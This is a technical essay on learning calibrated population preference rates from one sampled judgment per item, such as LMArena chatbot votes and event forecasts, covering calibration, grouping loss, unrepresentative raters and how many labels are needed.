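# Learning calibrated probabilities when each example has only one sampled judgment

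## The task: a population's rate from one judgment per item

Many datasets hold only one yes-or-no judgment per case, such as which of two answers one rater preferred or whether an event happened. People usually want a rate from such data, such as the percentage of people who would prefer one answer to the other. A model can learn these rates from single judgments, even though no individual case shows the rate.

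LMArena (2025), a website where visitors compare chatbots, released a dataset of this kind with 140,000 conversations. Each row holds one vote on two models' answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site, which then had that name, collects votes. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

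Almost every pair of answers in the LMArena data has only one vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue page for the data, lists 128,287 items, and the same request almost never recurs with a different pair of models. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) used 32,980 comparisons from an earlier release, each from a different conversation. Each row therefore records a single vote (0, 1 or a tie), not the share of people who would prefer answer B.

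### A judgment as a random draw

An item x is the thing being judged, together with everything the model sees about it. In the LMArena data, an item is the visitor's request and the two answers. A judgment y is one judge's verdict on an item, recorded as 1 for "B is better" and 0 for "A is better". Ties need their own rule, and the simplest is to drop them. The population preference rate q(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn member of the target population would give x a judgment of 1.

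*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) both model the judgment as a Bernoulli draw, where y is 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise. This draw combines two random steps. The first picks a person h at random, and in the second that person says yes with their own probability q_h(x). The population rate q(x) is the average of q_h(x) over everyone. If everyone had fixed opinions, every q_h(x) would be 0 or 1, and q(x) would be the fraction who prefer B.

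People do not always give the same judgment twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Where they had first called an answer only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models on the "much better" cases alone. The sample is small, but the finding is unsurprising. This inconsistency does not affect the Bernoulli model. A rate of 0.7 may mean that 70% of people always say yes and the rest always say no, or that each person says yes 70% of the time. In both cases, a randomly chosen person says yes with probability 0.7, so we cannot distinguish them from one vote per item.

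The assumption that each judge is a "randomly drawn member of the target population" is more doubtful. On LMArena the judge is the person who wrote the request, so the votes reflect the views of people who would make such a request, not those of the general public. The votes are also not fully independent, because about 30% of them are follow-ups within a session, generally by the same visitor. The longest session in the data has 118 votes.

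The notation also covers forecasts of events. In that case, x is the question plus the information available on the day of the forecast, y is the outcome, and q(x) is the chance of a yes given that information. The population is then a partly imaginary one of events with the same x, rather than one of judges.

### One label and a thousand labels

Suppose q(x) = 0.7 for some item. Li and colleagues give the standard result that the average of m independent judgments has expected value q(x) and variance q(1 − q)/m. With m = 1, the variance is 0.21 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is then either 0 or 1, so it misses q(x) by 0.7 or 0.3. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single judgment gives the exact rate only if people are unanimous.

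One label gives little information about an item's rate. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, one yes moves the best guess from 1/2 to 2/3, whether the item's true rate is 0.55 or 0.95.

If 1,000 similar items all have q = 0.7 and each receives one judgment, the expected number of yes labels is 700. The standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.21), about 14.5, so about 95% of the time the count falls roughly between 672 and 728. The share of yes labels therefore estimates the common rate to within about 0.03, even though each item has only one label. If the rates are equal, this is as precise as asking 1,000 people about one item.

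A model can learn from groups of similar items without anyone sorting them by hand. It fits a function of x, so an adjustment that raises its output for one item also raises it for items with similar features. Each prediction therefore reflects the labels of many related items. If 70% of those labels are yes, the prediction settles near 0.7, provided the training objective is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities optimize its expected value. If the model treats two items as similar but people judge them differently, the model learns a rate between the two.

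### Majority answer, calibration, recovery

The claim that a model has learned human preferences can mean different things. The least demanding meaning is that the model predicts the majority answer, which is yes where q(x) is above one half and no where it is below. By this standard, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 are equivalent. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, observe that most evaluations test only whether a model predicts the majority answer.

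Calibration is a property of groups of items. A model is calibrated if, among the items it gives a prediction of p, a fraction p turn out to be yes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that an event forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that about 30% of the events with that forecast should not happen.

Recovery is stricter than calibration because it requires the prediction to be close to q(x) for each item. Exact recovery implies calibration. If every item with a prediction of 0.7 has a true rate of 0.7, then 70% of their judgments will be yes, apart from sampling error. But calibrated predictions can still be far from q(x) for individual items.

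If answer A contains an obvious blunder in 500 items, so that q = 0.9, and the two answers differ only in tone in another 500, so that q = 0.5, the expected number of yes labels is 450 + 250 = 700. A model that outputs 0.7 for every item is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the items with that prediction turn out yes. But its prediction is 0.2 too low for every blunder and 0.2 too high for every difference in tone. Its accuracy is still as high as any predictor can expect, because answering "B" every time agrees with 70% of the judgments and no answer can be expected to do better on the evenly split items. The model therefore meets both of the weaker goals without distinguishing a blunder from a difference in tone.

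Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the missing part the grouping loss. For squared error, it is the variance of the true rates among items that share a prediction, which is 0.2² = 0.04 in the example. In their higher-stakes illustration, a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer, but the group may consist of one subgroup where everyone has it and another where 20% do. They also collected passages from research papers in which researchers mistake calibrated scores for true probabilities, which they call a common confusion.

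Calibration to a population has to be measured against individual judgments rather than majority labels. Baan and colleagues took sentence pairs with 100 human judgments each and used the human shares themselves as predictions. They scored these predictions in the usual way, against the majority label, with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The human shares had an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. Their top answer always matches the majority, so their accuracy is 1, while their confidence is correctly below 1. Li and colleagues, whose stated target is the population rate, still compute their calibration error against majority labels, so their mean squared error against the rates is a better measure of how well they recover them.

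### A rate is different from confidence

A model may be 95% confident that most people prefer answer B when only 60% do, and both numbers can be right. With complete information about the item, the model's confidence in the majority answer would rise to 100%, but q(x), the share of people who prefer B, would stay at 0.6.

Most research on the confidence of AI systems concerns the first number. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, argue that it is poorly suited to tasks such as detecting sarcasm or offensive language, where part of the uncertainty lies in the text and in the variety of readers. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, go further and argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of answers is the correct thing to learn, not a noisy measurement of a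 single truth.

That seems right for politeness or taste, but some disagreement isn't legitimate, because raters also get tired and make errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions raters who favor a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is false. All of these habits are part of q(x). A rate of 0.7 means that 70% of the population would pick B, not that B has a 70% chance of being the better answer. Ni and colleagues tried to keep carelessness out of their most contested test items by requiring at least two dissenters on each, but that filter can't be applied when each item has only one judgment.

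A language model's answer probability is also different from q(x). A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so if it is asked "A or B?", its answer probability is the probability that it would produce "B". *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) obtains an automated judge's distribution over ratings this way, then adjusts it to be closer to human ratings. Without such correction, the answer probability is a poor stand-in for the human split. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The rank correlations between the spread of each model's answers and the spread of the human answers were between 0.20 and 0.24.

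A much smaller model reached 0.47 after fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task). Only three to five people had labeled each comment, so the human spread is a rough estimate and even a perfect predictor would fall short of 1. This limitation applied equally to all five models.

More reasoning does not by itself make a model better at predicting how people's judgments split. Ni and colleagues compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers against ordinary chat models built on the same base. On the most contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of the comparisons. Asking a model to write out a probability worked better than counting its sampled answers in 98% of the comparisons on those items. The models were of the DeepSeek-R1 generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

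### Who needs the rates

Builders of automated judges have the most direct use for these population rates. An automated judge is a language model that compares answers in place of people. Li and colleagues want it to distinguish a 50/50 split from an 80/20 one, a difference that a verdict alone doesn't show. Reward models also need to capture this difference. A reward model gives each output a numerical score, called a reward, and training pushes a language model toward outputs with high expected reward. The reward model learns to score from records of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. If it mistakes a 55/45 preference for a 95/5 one, training will push hard toward something that nearly half the population likes less.

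Survey researchers want to know how people would answer a question before they pay for the survey. Polls ask many people the same question, so Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, could train on the share of people who gave each answer. They had 3,362 questions with answer distributions for many subpopulations, and fine-tuning reduced the gap between predicted and human responses by up to 46% compared with their baselines.

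Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, instead used individual answers, 2.9 million of them from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Each combination of question and experimental condition has about 480 answers on average. But the model's input also includes participant details such as age, income and politics, so most items probably occur only once or a handful of times, which is close to one judgment per item. On studies absent from the training data, their strongest model's predictions were 26% closer to the human distributions than those of the model they started from.

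In forecasting, each question resolves once, so it has only one outcome to train on. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model is called a policy, meaning a distribution over outputs that training shifts toward those with higher rewards. The policy reads a question and some news headlines and writes a probability p, and the reward is −(p − y)². For a forecast of 0.7, the reward is −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not. A researcher can check q(x) for a pair of chatbot answers by asking ten more people to judge the same pair, but a forecaster can never check it for any one question, because an event such as an election does not repeat.

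## What single judgments can and cannot determine

If each judge is drawn at random from the population, whatever the item, then single judgments identify q(x), the population preference rate for each item x. "Identify" here means that only one value of q(x) would fit unlimited data of the same kind. Identification does not determine how many judgments a model needs in practice.

The derivation takes one line. Write P(h | x) for the probability that the person who judges item x is h. The share of yes among judgments of x is then

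P(y = 1 | x) = Σ P(h | x) q_h(x), summed over all people h.

If each item's judge is drawn at random from the population, P(h | x) equals h's share of the population for every item, so the sum is q(x) by definition. A model trained on these labels with a proper scoring rule therefore has q(x) as its target, even if every judgment comes from a different judge and concerns a different item.

Researchers often take this condition for granted. For example, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) assume in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that requests reach annotators at random, so a person's tastes are unrelated to the requests they see. This assumption fits a paid annotation project better than LMArena, where visitors judge answers to their own requests.

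### Judges who are not a random draw

Suppose group A is 60% of the population and approves of some type of answer at a rate of 0.8, while group B is the other 40% and approves at a rate of 0.3. The population rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If B supplies only 10% of the labels, the share of yes labels is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the model learns 0.75. The model will look perfectly calibrated on held-out labels from the same source, because 75% of those are yes too. Collecting more labels from that source makes the estimate of 0.75 more precise but doesn't correct the error.

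A pool of judges with the right overall composition is not enough either. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the labels on programming items and 10% of those on poetry items, and both groups approve at the same rates as before. With five programming items for every three poetry items, A supplies exactly 60% of all labels, so the pool matches the population. The population rate is 0.60 for both kinds of item, but the model learns 0.75 for programming and 0.35 for poetry, solely because the two groups labeled each kind in different proportions.

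One way to correct this is to reweight the labels, multiplying each label's contribution to the training loss by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the labels. In the first example, A's labels get a weight of 0.6/0.9, about 0.67, and B's get 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted share of yes is then 0.60, the correct value. However, the estimate is noisier because a tenth of the labels now carries 40% of the weight. It is roughly as precise as an estimate from half as many randomly drawn judges.

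Pollsters also use multilevel regression with poststratification, which gives better estimates for small groups. The regression predicts the probability of a yes from the item and from the judge's characteristics, such as age, education and region. Because it is multilevel, it estimates a small group's rate partly from that group's own labels and partly from the pattern in similar groups. Suppose a small group has only four labels, all of them no, and the pattern in similar groups predicts a rate of 0.3. If the regression gives that prediction the same weight as ten labels, its estimate is (0 + 10 × 0.3)/14, about 0.21, instead of an implausible 0. Poststratification then averages the predictions for all groups, weighting each by its share of the population, which usually comes from a census. With A and B this gives 0.60 again.

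A language model can replace the regression if its input includes details about the judge, as in the data of Kolluri and colleagues. The user uses the model to make a prediction for each group, then takes the weighted average of the predictions.

Both repairs assume that the dataset records each judge's group and that the groups' population shares are known, so neither works with anonymous votes. Both also assume that the members of a group who judged are like those who didn't. If the members of B who volunteer approve at 0.5, while B as a whole approves at 0.3, either method gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Each group must also have judged items of the relevant kind. If nobody in B judged any poetry, reweighting has no labels from B to weight, and the regression has to extrapolate from B's judgments of other things.

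### Split opinions and look-alike items

Even with ideally chosen judges, having only one label per item can leave the individual rates undetermined. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. For a large group of scans, it predicts 50%. Perhaps all the scans are ambiguous, with q = 0.5. Or perhaps half clearly need a cast (q = 1), half clearly don't (q = 0), and the model can't tell them apart. If no scan appears twice, half the labels are yes in either case. A prediction of 0.5 is calibrated in both cases, but it recovers the individual rates only if the scans are ambiguous.

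This is compatible with the identification result, which assumes unlimited labels for every scan. Here each scan has only one label, and nothing in the model's input would let it sort the scans.

If a second doctor independently judges every scan, we can distinguish ambiguous scans from a mixture of clear ones. Ambiguous scans produce the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, while the mixture produces only 00 and 11, because doctors never disagree about clear scans.

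The same test works in less extreme cases. Take the earlier mixture of 500 blunders (q = 0.9) and 500 differences in tone (q = 0.5), all with a prediction of 0.7. Compared with 1,000 items that really are all at 0.7, this mixture produces fewer split pairs:

| Items that share a prediction | 00 | 01 or 10 | 11 | Variance of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |
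| All at 0.7 | 9% | 42% | 49% | 0 |
| Half at 0.5, half at 0.9 | 13% | 34% | 53% | 0.04 |

The share of 11 pairs in the last column is the average of q² over the group, because two independent judgments of an item are both yes with probability q². Subtracting the square of the overall yes rate gives the variance of q, which is 0.53 − 0.7² = 0.04 in the last row. This variance is the grouping loss of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, which cannot be determined from single labels in such a group. The pairs show that the group is a mixture, but not which items are the blunders. To identify those, the model still has to learn a feature that separates them from the other items.

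Ahdritz and colleagues turn this idea into a general method in which models predict a distribution of rates instead of a single rate. For the ambiguous scans, the correct prediction puts all its weight on a rate of 0.5, and for the mixture it puts half on 0 and half on 1. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among items with the same predicted distribution, the true rates follow that distribution.

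Nobody observes an item's true rate q, so the researchers define a weaker version of higher-order calibration for data with k independent labels per item, which requires the predicted distribution of k-label sets to match the observed one. With k labels per item, a model can learn the averages of q, q² and so on up to the kth power. Two labels are therefore enough to learn a group's average judgment variance, since q(1 − q) involves only q and q². Other measures of disagreement, such as Shannon entropy, need more labels. The bound on the gap between the k-label version and full higher-order calibration shrinks as 1/√k, so going from two labels to eight only halves it.

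Their simplest procedure sorts items into groups by an ordinary trained model's predictions. For each group, it collects items with k labels each and uses the observed mix of label sets as the prediction. Their bound implies that about 1,000 items with two labels each are enough to estimate one group's distribution of pairs to within 0.05 on the scale of the rate, with 95% confidence.

The procedure was tested on 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people as one of ten things, such as a truck or a deer. Using more labels per image gave better estimates of how much people disagreed, and going beyond two labels helped substantially. Images where the uncertainty came mostly from the model's own limitations tended to show objects from odd angles or in tight crops, though people still recognized them easily. Images where it came mostly from human disagreement were generally blurry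 or otherwise ambiguous.

A model can also learn to predict pairs of labels directly. Ahdritz and colleagues credit the two-label case to *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), which trains a model by minimizing a proper loss over pairs. Such a model's predictions show how much a first answer would change its prediction of the second. A first yes leaves the probability of a second yes at 0.5 for an ambiguous scan but raises it to 1 for a scan from the clear mixture. In the blunder-and-tone group, a first yes raises it from 0.7 to 0.53/0.7, or about 0.76.

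Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, studied how fast a researcher can measure errors in such predictions. Their models output two numbers, a mean m and a variance σ² of the rates among items with that output. If both are correct, the total variance of a judgment splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of q(1 − q) + σ².

For the blunder-and-tone group this is 0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04. The 0.17 is judgment variance, which no predictor can remove, and the 0.04 would disappear if the model learned to recognize blunders.

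To check the model's two outputs, Ciosek and colleagues fit one curve to the first label in each pair and another to the product of the two labels, which is 1 only when both labels are 1. They first add a little random noise to the outputs, because without it the check's error might not shrink as data accumulate. With the noise, the error shrinks like 1/√n for n label pairs, up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can do better than 1/√n. So when label pairs are available, checking the variance as well as the mean is only slightly less precise than checking the mean alone. The guarantee covers the model with the noise added, so a developer would have to deploy that version.

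Pairs of judgments on the same example are hard to get. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as a case where they cannot exist, because each outcome happens once per patient. The same is true of elections and other one-time events. If a forecaster gives candidate A a 50% chance in each of a hundred elections and A wins half of them, all hundred may have been toss-ups, or fifty may have been sure wins and fifty sure losses that better information would have told apart.

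### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within them

A second judgment from a different person doesn't show why people disagree. A yes rate of 0.7 could mean that 70% of people always say yes to the item and 30% always say no, or that each person says yes 70% of the time. In both cases, two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Even a thousand labels for the item, each from a different person, would not distinguish the two cases.

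Asking the same person twice would distinguish fixed opinions from random ones. If opinions are fixed, nobody changes their answer, but if they are random, 42% of the repeats differ. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a formula for the cases between these two. The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, is twice the variance across people of q_h(x), each person's own rate. The paper uses a scale from −1 to 1, where the factor is one half instead of two. For groups A and B, if everyone in a group has that group's rate, two random people disagree 48% of the time and one person's two answers differ 36% of the time. The gap is 0.12, so the variance is 0.06.

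*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how inconsistent repeated judgments can be. When its ten participants repeated their judgments after three days, they picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Random choice would give 50% agreement. People who each choose their favored side 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time on average, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

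These figures are rough because they come from only ten people, and even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% range for the overall rate would be about 57% to 79%. A shift to "about the same" also counts as a failure to agree, so not every change was a reversal. The study can't measure how much people lastingly disagree with each other, because no two participants judged the same pair. Each judged answers to their own requests, written using their own personal details.

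The formula also assumes that a person's two answers are independent, apart from the influence of that person's stable taste. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they look more consistent than they are, and the formula overstates lasting disagreement. The three-day gap and the hidden first answers were meant to reduce this problem.

A forced choice can also hide indifference. Saravanan and colleagues show that a 50/50 split on an item fits at least three populations: one where everyone wavers, one where two halves hold firm, opposite views, and one where nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. If 70% of judgments favor B, as many as 60% of all judgments could be coin flips by indifferent people, with the other 40% all favoring B, because 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. A "tie" button measures indifference directly, so dropping the ties from LMArena's votes discards that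 information.

The distinction affects what a developer should do next. Wavering calls for averaging out the noise, firm disagreement for answers that suit different users, and indifference for asking people a better question. Saravanan and colleagues simulated these three situations with identical yes-or-no statistics. A rule that used only anonymous labels, 512 per item, chose the right response about as often as chance. Repeated judgments from the same person let the rule detect firm disagreement, and a tie option let it detect indifference. It needed both to identify all three situations reliably. The simulations follow the theory's own assumptions, so they show what the extra data can do in principle, not how common each situation is among real raters.

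Carelessness creates a related ambiguity. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models a user who answers with attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If a share p of the population prefers model A's answer, this user picks it with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). A careless user's labels are closer to an even split than the population's preferences are. Both p = 0.6 with η = 1 and p = 1 with η = 0.2 give a 60% chance of picking A, so no number of such labels can distinguish the two cases.

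This is harmless if q(x) is how people answer, carelessness included, but it matters if the target is how people would answer if they paid attention. Cai and Li get around the problem by comparing two models whose average win rate is already known, say 70% for the stronger one, and looking at each user's whole history. A user who picks the stronger model only 54% of the time would have an estimated η of 0.2, and the developer could drop that user's labels. This method requires many judgments per user and the assumption that equally attentive users have the same average preference between the models. An attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, and filtering out such users would bias the rate against their taste.

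### The average and the mix of tastes

Even with attentive, perfectly representative judges, single comparisons determine only the average preference, not the distribution of tastes behind it. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a standard choice model from economics. Each answer has measurable features, such as length or formality, and each person has a weight for each feature. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first answer's weighted sum of features minus the second's.

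If half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every comparison averages to 50%, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. Suppose half the users have a weight of 2 on answer length and the other half have a weight of −2. When two answers differ in length by one unit, the two halves prefer the longer one with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, which average to 0.5. A population that doesn't care about length also gives 0.5. The two populations have the same average preference on every possible pair of answers, so no number of single comparisons from different people can distinguish them.

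Chidambaram and colleagues propose offering three answers instead of two, so that one choice per person is enough to expose the division. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths of −1, 0 and 1. Indifferent users choose each a third of the time. In the divided population, the medium answer gets about 12% of the choices, and the short and long answers get 44% each.

They rely on a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) that with at least three options, the choices determine the full distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the weights combine in the simple linear way described above, that extreme weights be rare enough, and that the features vary freely around zero. It also requires that people's tastes be independent of the options they see, which is the random assignment condition again. Many varied two-way comparisons from each person would also work, but the number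 needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice among short phrases about personality. The researchers inferred the types from these choices and trained a language model for each type. With two options per choice, the best models for the two opposite types predicted their type's preferences 51.5% and 55.0% of the time. With three options, both reached 58.4%, still well below the 76% and 77% reached by models trained with every user's type given. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly with three options, from 65.1% to 63.4%. The theorem guarantees separation with unlimited data, but in practice one choice per user still seems to leave a lot of noise.

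None of this is a defect for someone who only wants q(x), since the average is the target. The mix matters when somebody uses the rates for another purpose, such as serving a population where the two halves are no longer equal, or measuring how much people gain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward across users.

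A comparison shows which answer a person prefers, but only indirectly how strongly. Suppose 80% of users prefer answer B by 1 unit and 20% prefer A by 6 units. In the choice model above, B wins about 58.5% of the comparisons, although the average user is 0.4 units worse off with it. B would win at about the same rate if everyone preferred it by 0.34 units. A developer who reads the learned rate as a measure of average benefit would treat these two populations alike.

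### Confidence intervals for a single item

A confidence interval would show how far a predicted rate might be from q(x). *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) examines whether a method can provide one without any assumptions about q. For a new item from the same source, the interval only has to contain q(x) with a probability of, say, 90%, on average over items. Barber proved that if items never recur, any such interval must also contain the item's label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The interval must therefore often extend to 0 or 1, so it can't consistently be a narrow range around a rate such as 0.7.

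The argument extends the X-ray example. Suppose every item in a population has q = 0.7. Now suppose we make a very long list of these items and permanently set each item's rate to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 otherwise. People are then unanimous about every item on the list. If the list is long enough, a sample from it almost certainly contains no item twice, so each label is yes with probability 0.7, independently of the others, just as in the original population. A method given the same data produces the same intervals. For the unanimous items, those intervals must contain the true rates, which equal the labels. They must therefore contain the labels just as often in the original population, where every true rate is 0.7.

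Barber also derived a lower bound on the average length of the intervals. At 90% coverage, the bound is 0.9 if every item has q = 0.5, and 0.83 if every item has q = 0.7. It falls to 0.25 if every item has q = 0.05, because near-unanimous labels leave less uncertainty. The bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, so collecting more of them cannot bring the average length below it.

This limits what can be guaranteed, but predictions can still be good. If every rate really is 0.7, an ordinary model will learn something close to 0.7 from a few thousand labels. Proving that it has done so requires ruling out the list of coin flips, for example by assuming that similar items have similar rates. Barber notes that when the degree of smoothness is known, standard methods give intervals that shrink as data accumulate. Those intervals can't be trusted if the smoothness assumption is wrong.

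Intervals can be narrower when items recur. For n labels spread over M equally likely items, Lee and Barber (2021) found in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that intervals can shrink toward zero if M is much smaller than n², and that their shortest possible length scales as M^(1/4)/√n. With 100,000 labels and a million possible items, this ratio is 0.1, even though about 90% of the items never appear in the data. With ten billion possible items, it is 1, and the intervals stay wide.

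The n² comes from counting pairs of labels that fall on the same item, as in the birthday problem. If 100,000 labels are spread over a million items, about 5,000 pairs of labels share an item, and those pairs allow a direct estimate of the model's error. With ten billion items, the expected number is about half a pair. LMArena's data are much closer to the second case, because almost every pair of answers has a single vote. Knowing exactly how likely each item is to appear doesn't improve the bound, because the uncertainty is about the judgments.

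The average rate over a group of items is easier to determine than the rate for a single item. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that valid intervals exist for the average rate within each of a fixed number of groups, such as all items with predictions between 0.65 and 0.75, without any assumption about q. With ten groups, 1,000 fresh labels in each and a yes share of about 0.7, their formula gives a margin of about ±0.07 that holds for all ten groups at once with 90% confidence. Single labels can therefore certify that a model is approximately calibrated, but the interval would be equally valid whether all 1,000 items had a q of 0.7 or 700 were unanimous yeses and 300 unanimous noes.

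## How many judgments, and whether to repeat items

The number of judgments a model needs depends mainly on how much one item's label reveals about the rates of other items. Real data lie between two extremes. In the earlier example, 1,000 items shared a rate of 0.7, and one label on each was enough to estimate it to within about 0.03. At the other extreme, the items have nothing in common, so labels on other items don't help, and each item needs 84 labels of its own to bring the standard error down to 0.05.

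### A formula, or only smoothness

If q(x) follows a known formula with d unknown parameters, the mean squared error of the rates fitted from n labels is about a constant times d/n. If that constant is 1, reaching a mean squared error of 0.01 (a typical miss of 0.1) takes 100 labels for one parameter and 1,000 for ten.

Now suppose we don't know a formula for the rate and assume only that items with similar features have similar rates. Each item has d features between 0 and 1, and changing them by h changes the rate by at most about h. A simple method divides the feature space into cells of width h and predicts the share of yes labels in each cell. Rates within a cell differ by up to about h, which adds an error of order h². There are 1/h^d cells with about nh^d labels each, so sampling noise adds an error of order 1/(nh^d). The total error is smallest when these two errors are about equal,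 and it is then of order n^(−2/(2+d)). No method achieves a better order for every smooth q.

| d | Labels for an error of 0.01, formula with d parameters | Labels for an error of 0.01, smooth in d features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 10 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 trillion |

These figures set all constants to 1, so only the growth matters. The method needs 100 labels per cell, and the number of cells grows from ten with one feature to ten billion with ten features.

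*Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2021) gives a more general version of the d/n rule. Excess loss is how much worse the fitted model's expected score is than that of the best model of the same kind. It is typically of order (c/n)^β, where c measures the model's complexity and β lies between 0.5 and 1. For the Brier score, the excess loss equals the mean squared error in q. For log loss, the mean squared error is at most half the excess loss. With c = 1,000, reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes 100,000 labels if β is 1 and ten million if β is 0.5.

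The guarantee applies to q only if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces q exactly. Otherwise the model converges to the best approximation it can represent. For example, a model that outputs the same number for every item settles at 0.7 on the earlier mixture of blunders and differences in tone, and its squared error stays at 0.04 however many labels it gets. Mey and Loog contrast this with methods that assume no formula, which eventually reach the true rates but can take arbitrarily long on some data.

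Neither column of the table fits a language model directly. Such a model has billions of parameters, so d/n would be useless if d were the parameter count. Training works with far fewer labels because the model has already learned from other text which items resemble each other. Singh and colleagues relied on this when they trained only a small two-layer network on fixed embeddings from large pretrained models, using datasets of 1,103 to 3,700 items. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text or an image.

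Nobody can compute the effective d of such a model in advance, so a developer has to measure how the error falls as the data grow. Suppose the Brier score on held-out labels is 0.200 after 10,000 training labels, 0.190 after 20,000 and 0.185 after 40,000. Each doubling improves the score by half as much as the one before. If this pattern continues, the score will level off at about 0.180, and another 40,000 labels would improve it by only 0.0025. The remaining 0.180 combines judgment variance and grouping loss, and the developer can't separate the two with only one label per item.

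### Structure in comparisons

The structure of pairwise comparisons can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer i a score w_i and sets the probability that i beats j to σ(w_i − w_j). For 1,000 answers there are 499,500 possible pairs but only 999 free parameters, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Judging each pair once therefore gives 500 labels per parameter, with no repeated judgments.

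Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that with one comparison for each pair of n answers, the squared error of the fitted probabilities is of order 1/n. If judges compare only a randomly chosen fraction p of the pairs, the error is of order 1/(pn), as long as p is not too small. For example, judging 5% of the pairs among 1,000 answers takes about 25,000 comparisons and gives a squared error of 0.02, if the constant factor in the error is 1.

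This efficiency depends on the scores describing people's choices well. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars, where buyers always pick a car with much better fuel economy and otherwise choose mainly by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of comparisons, and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%. If each car i had a single score wᵢ, then w₁ − w₂ would be larger than w₃ − w₄. Adding w₂ − w₃ to both sides gives w₁ − w₃ > w₂ − w₄, so car 1 would have to beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 87.5% of comparisons, while car 2 always beats car 4 because its fuel economy is much better. People who weigh both accuracy and tone in a chatbot's answer could easily produce the same pattern.

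When a score model is wrong in this way, more data doesn't fix it. In one of the researchers' simulations, the better of any two items won 90% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce this, because if A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 9 to 1, the scores imply that A beats C with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. The researchers fitted a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, and its error stayed about constant as the number of items grew.

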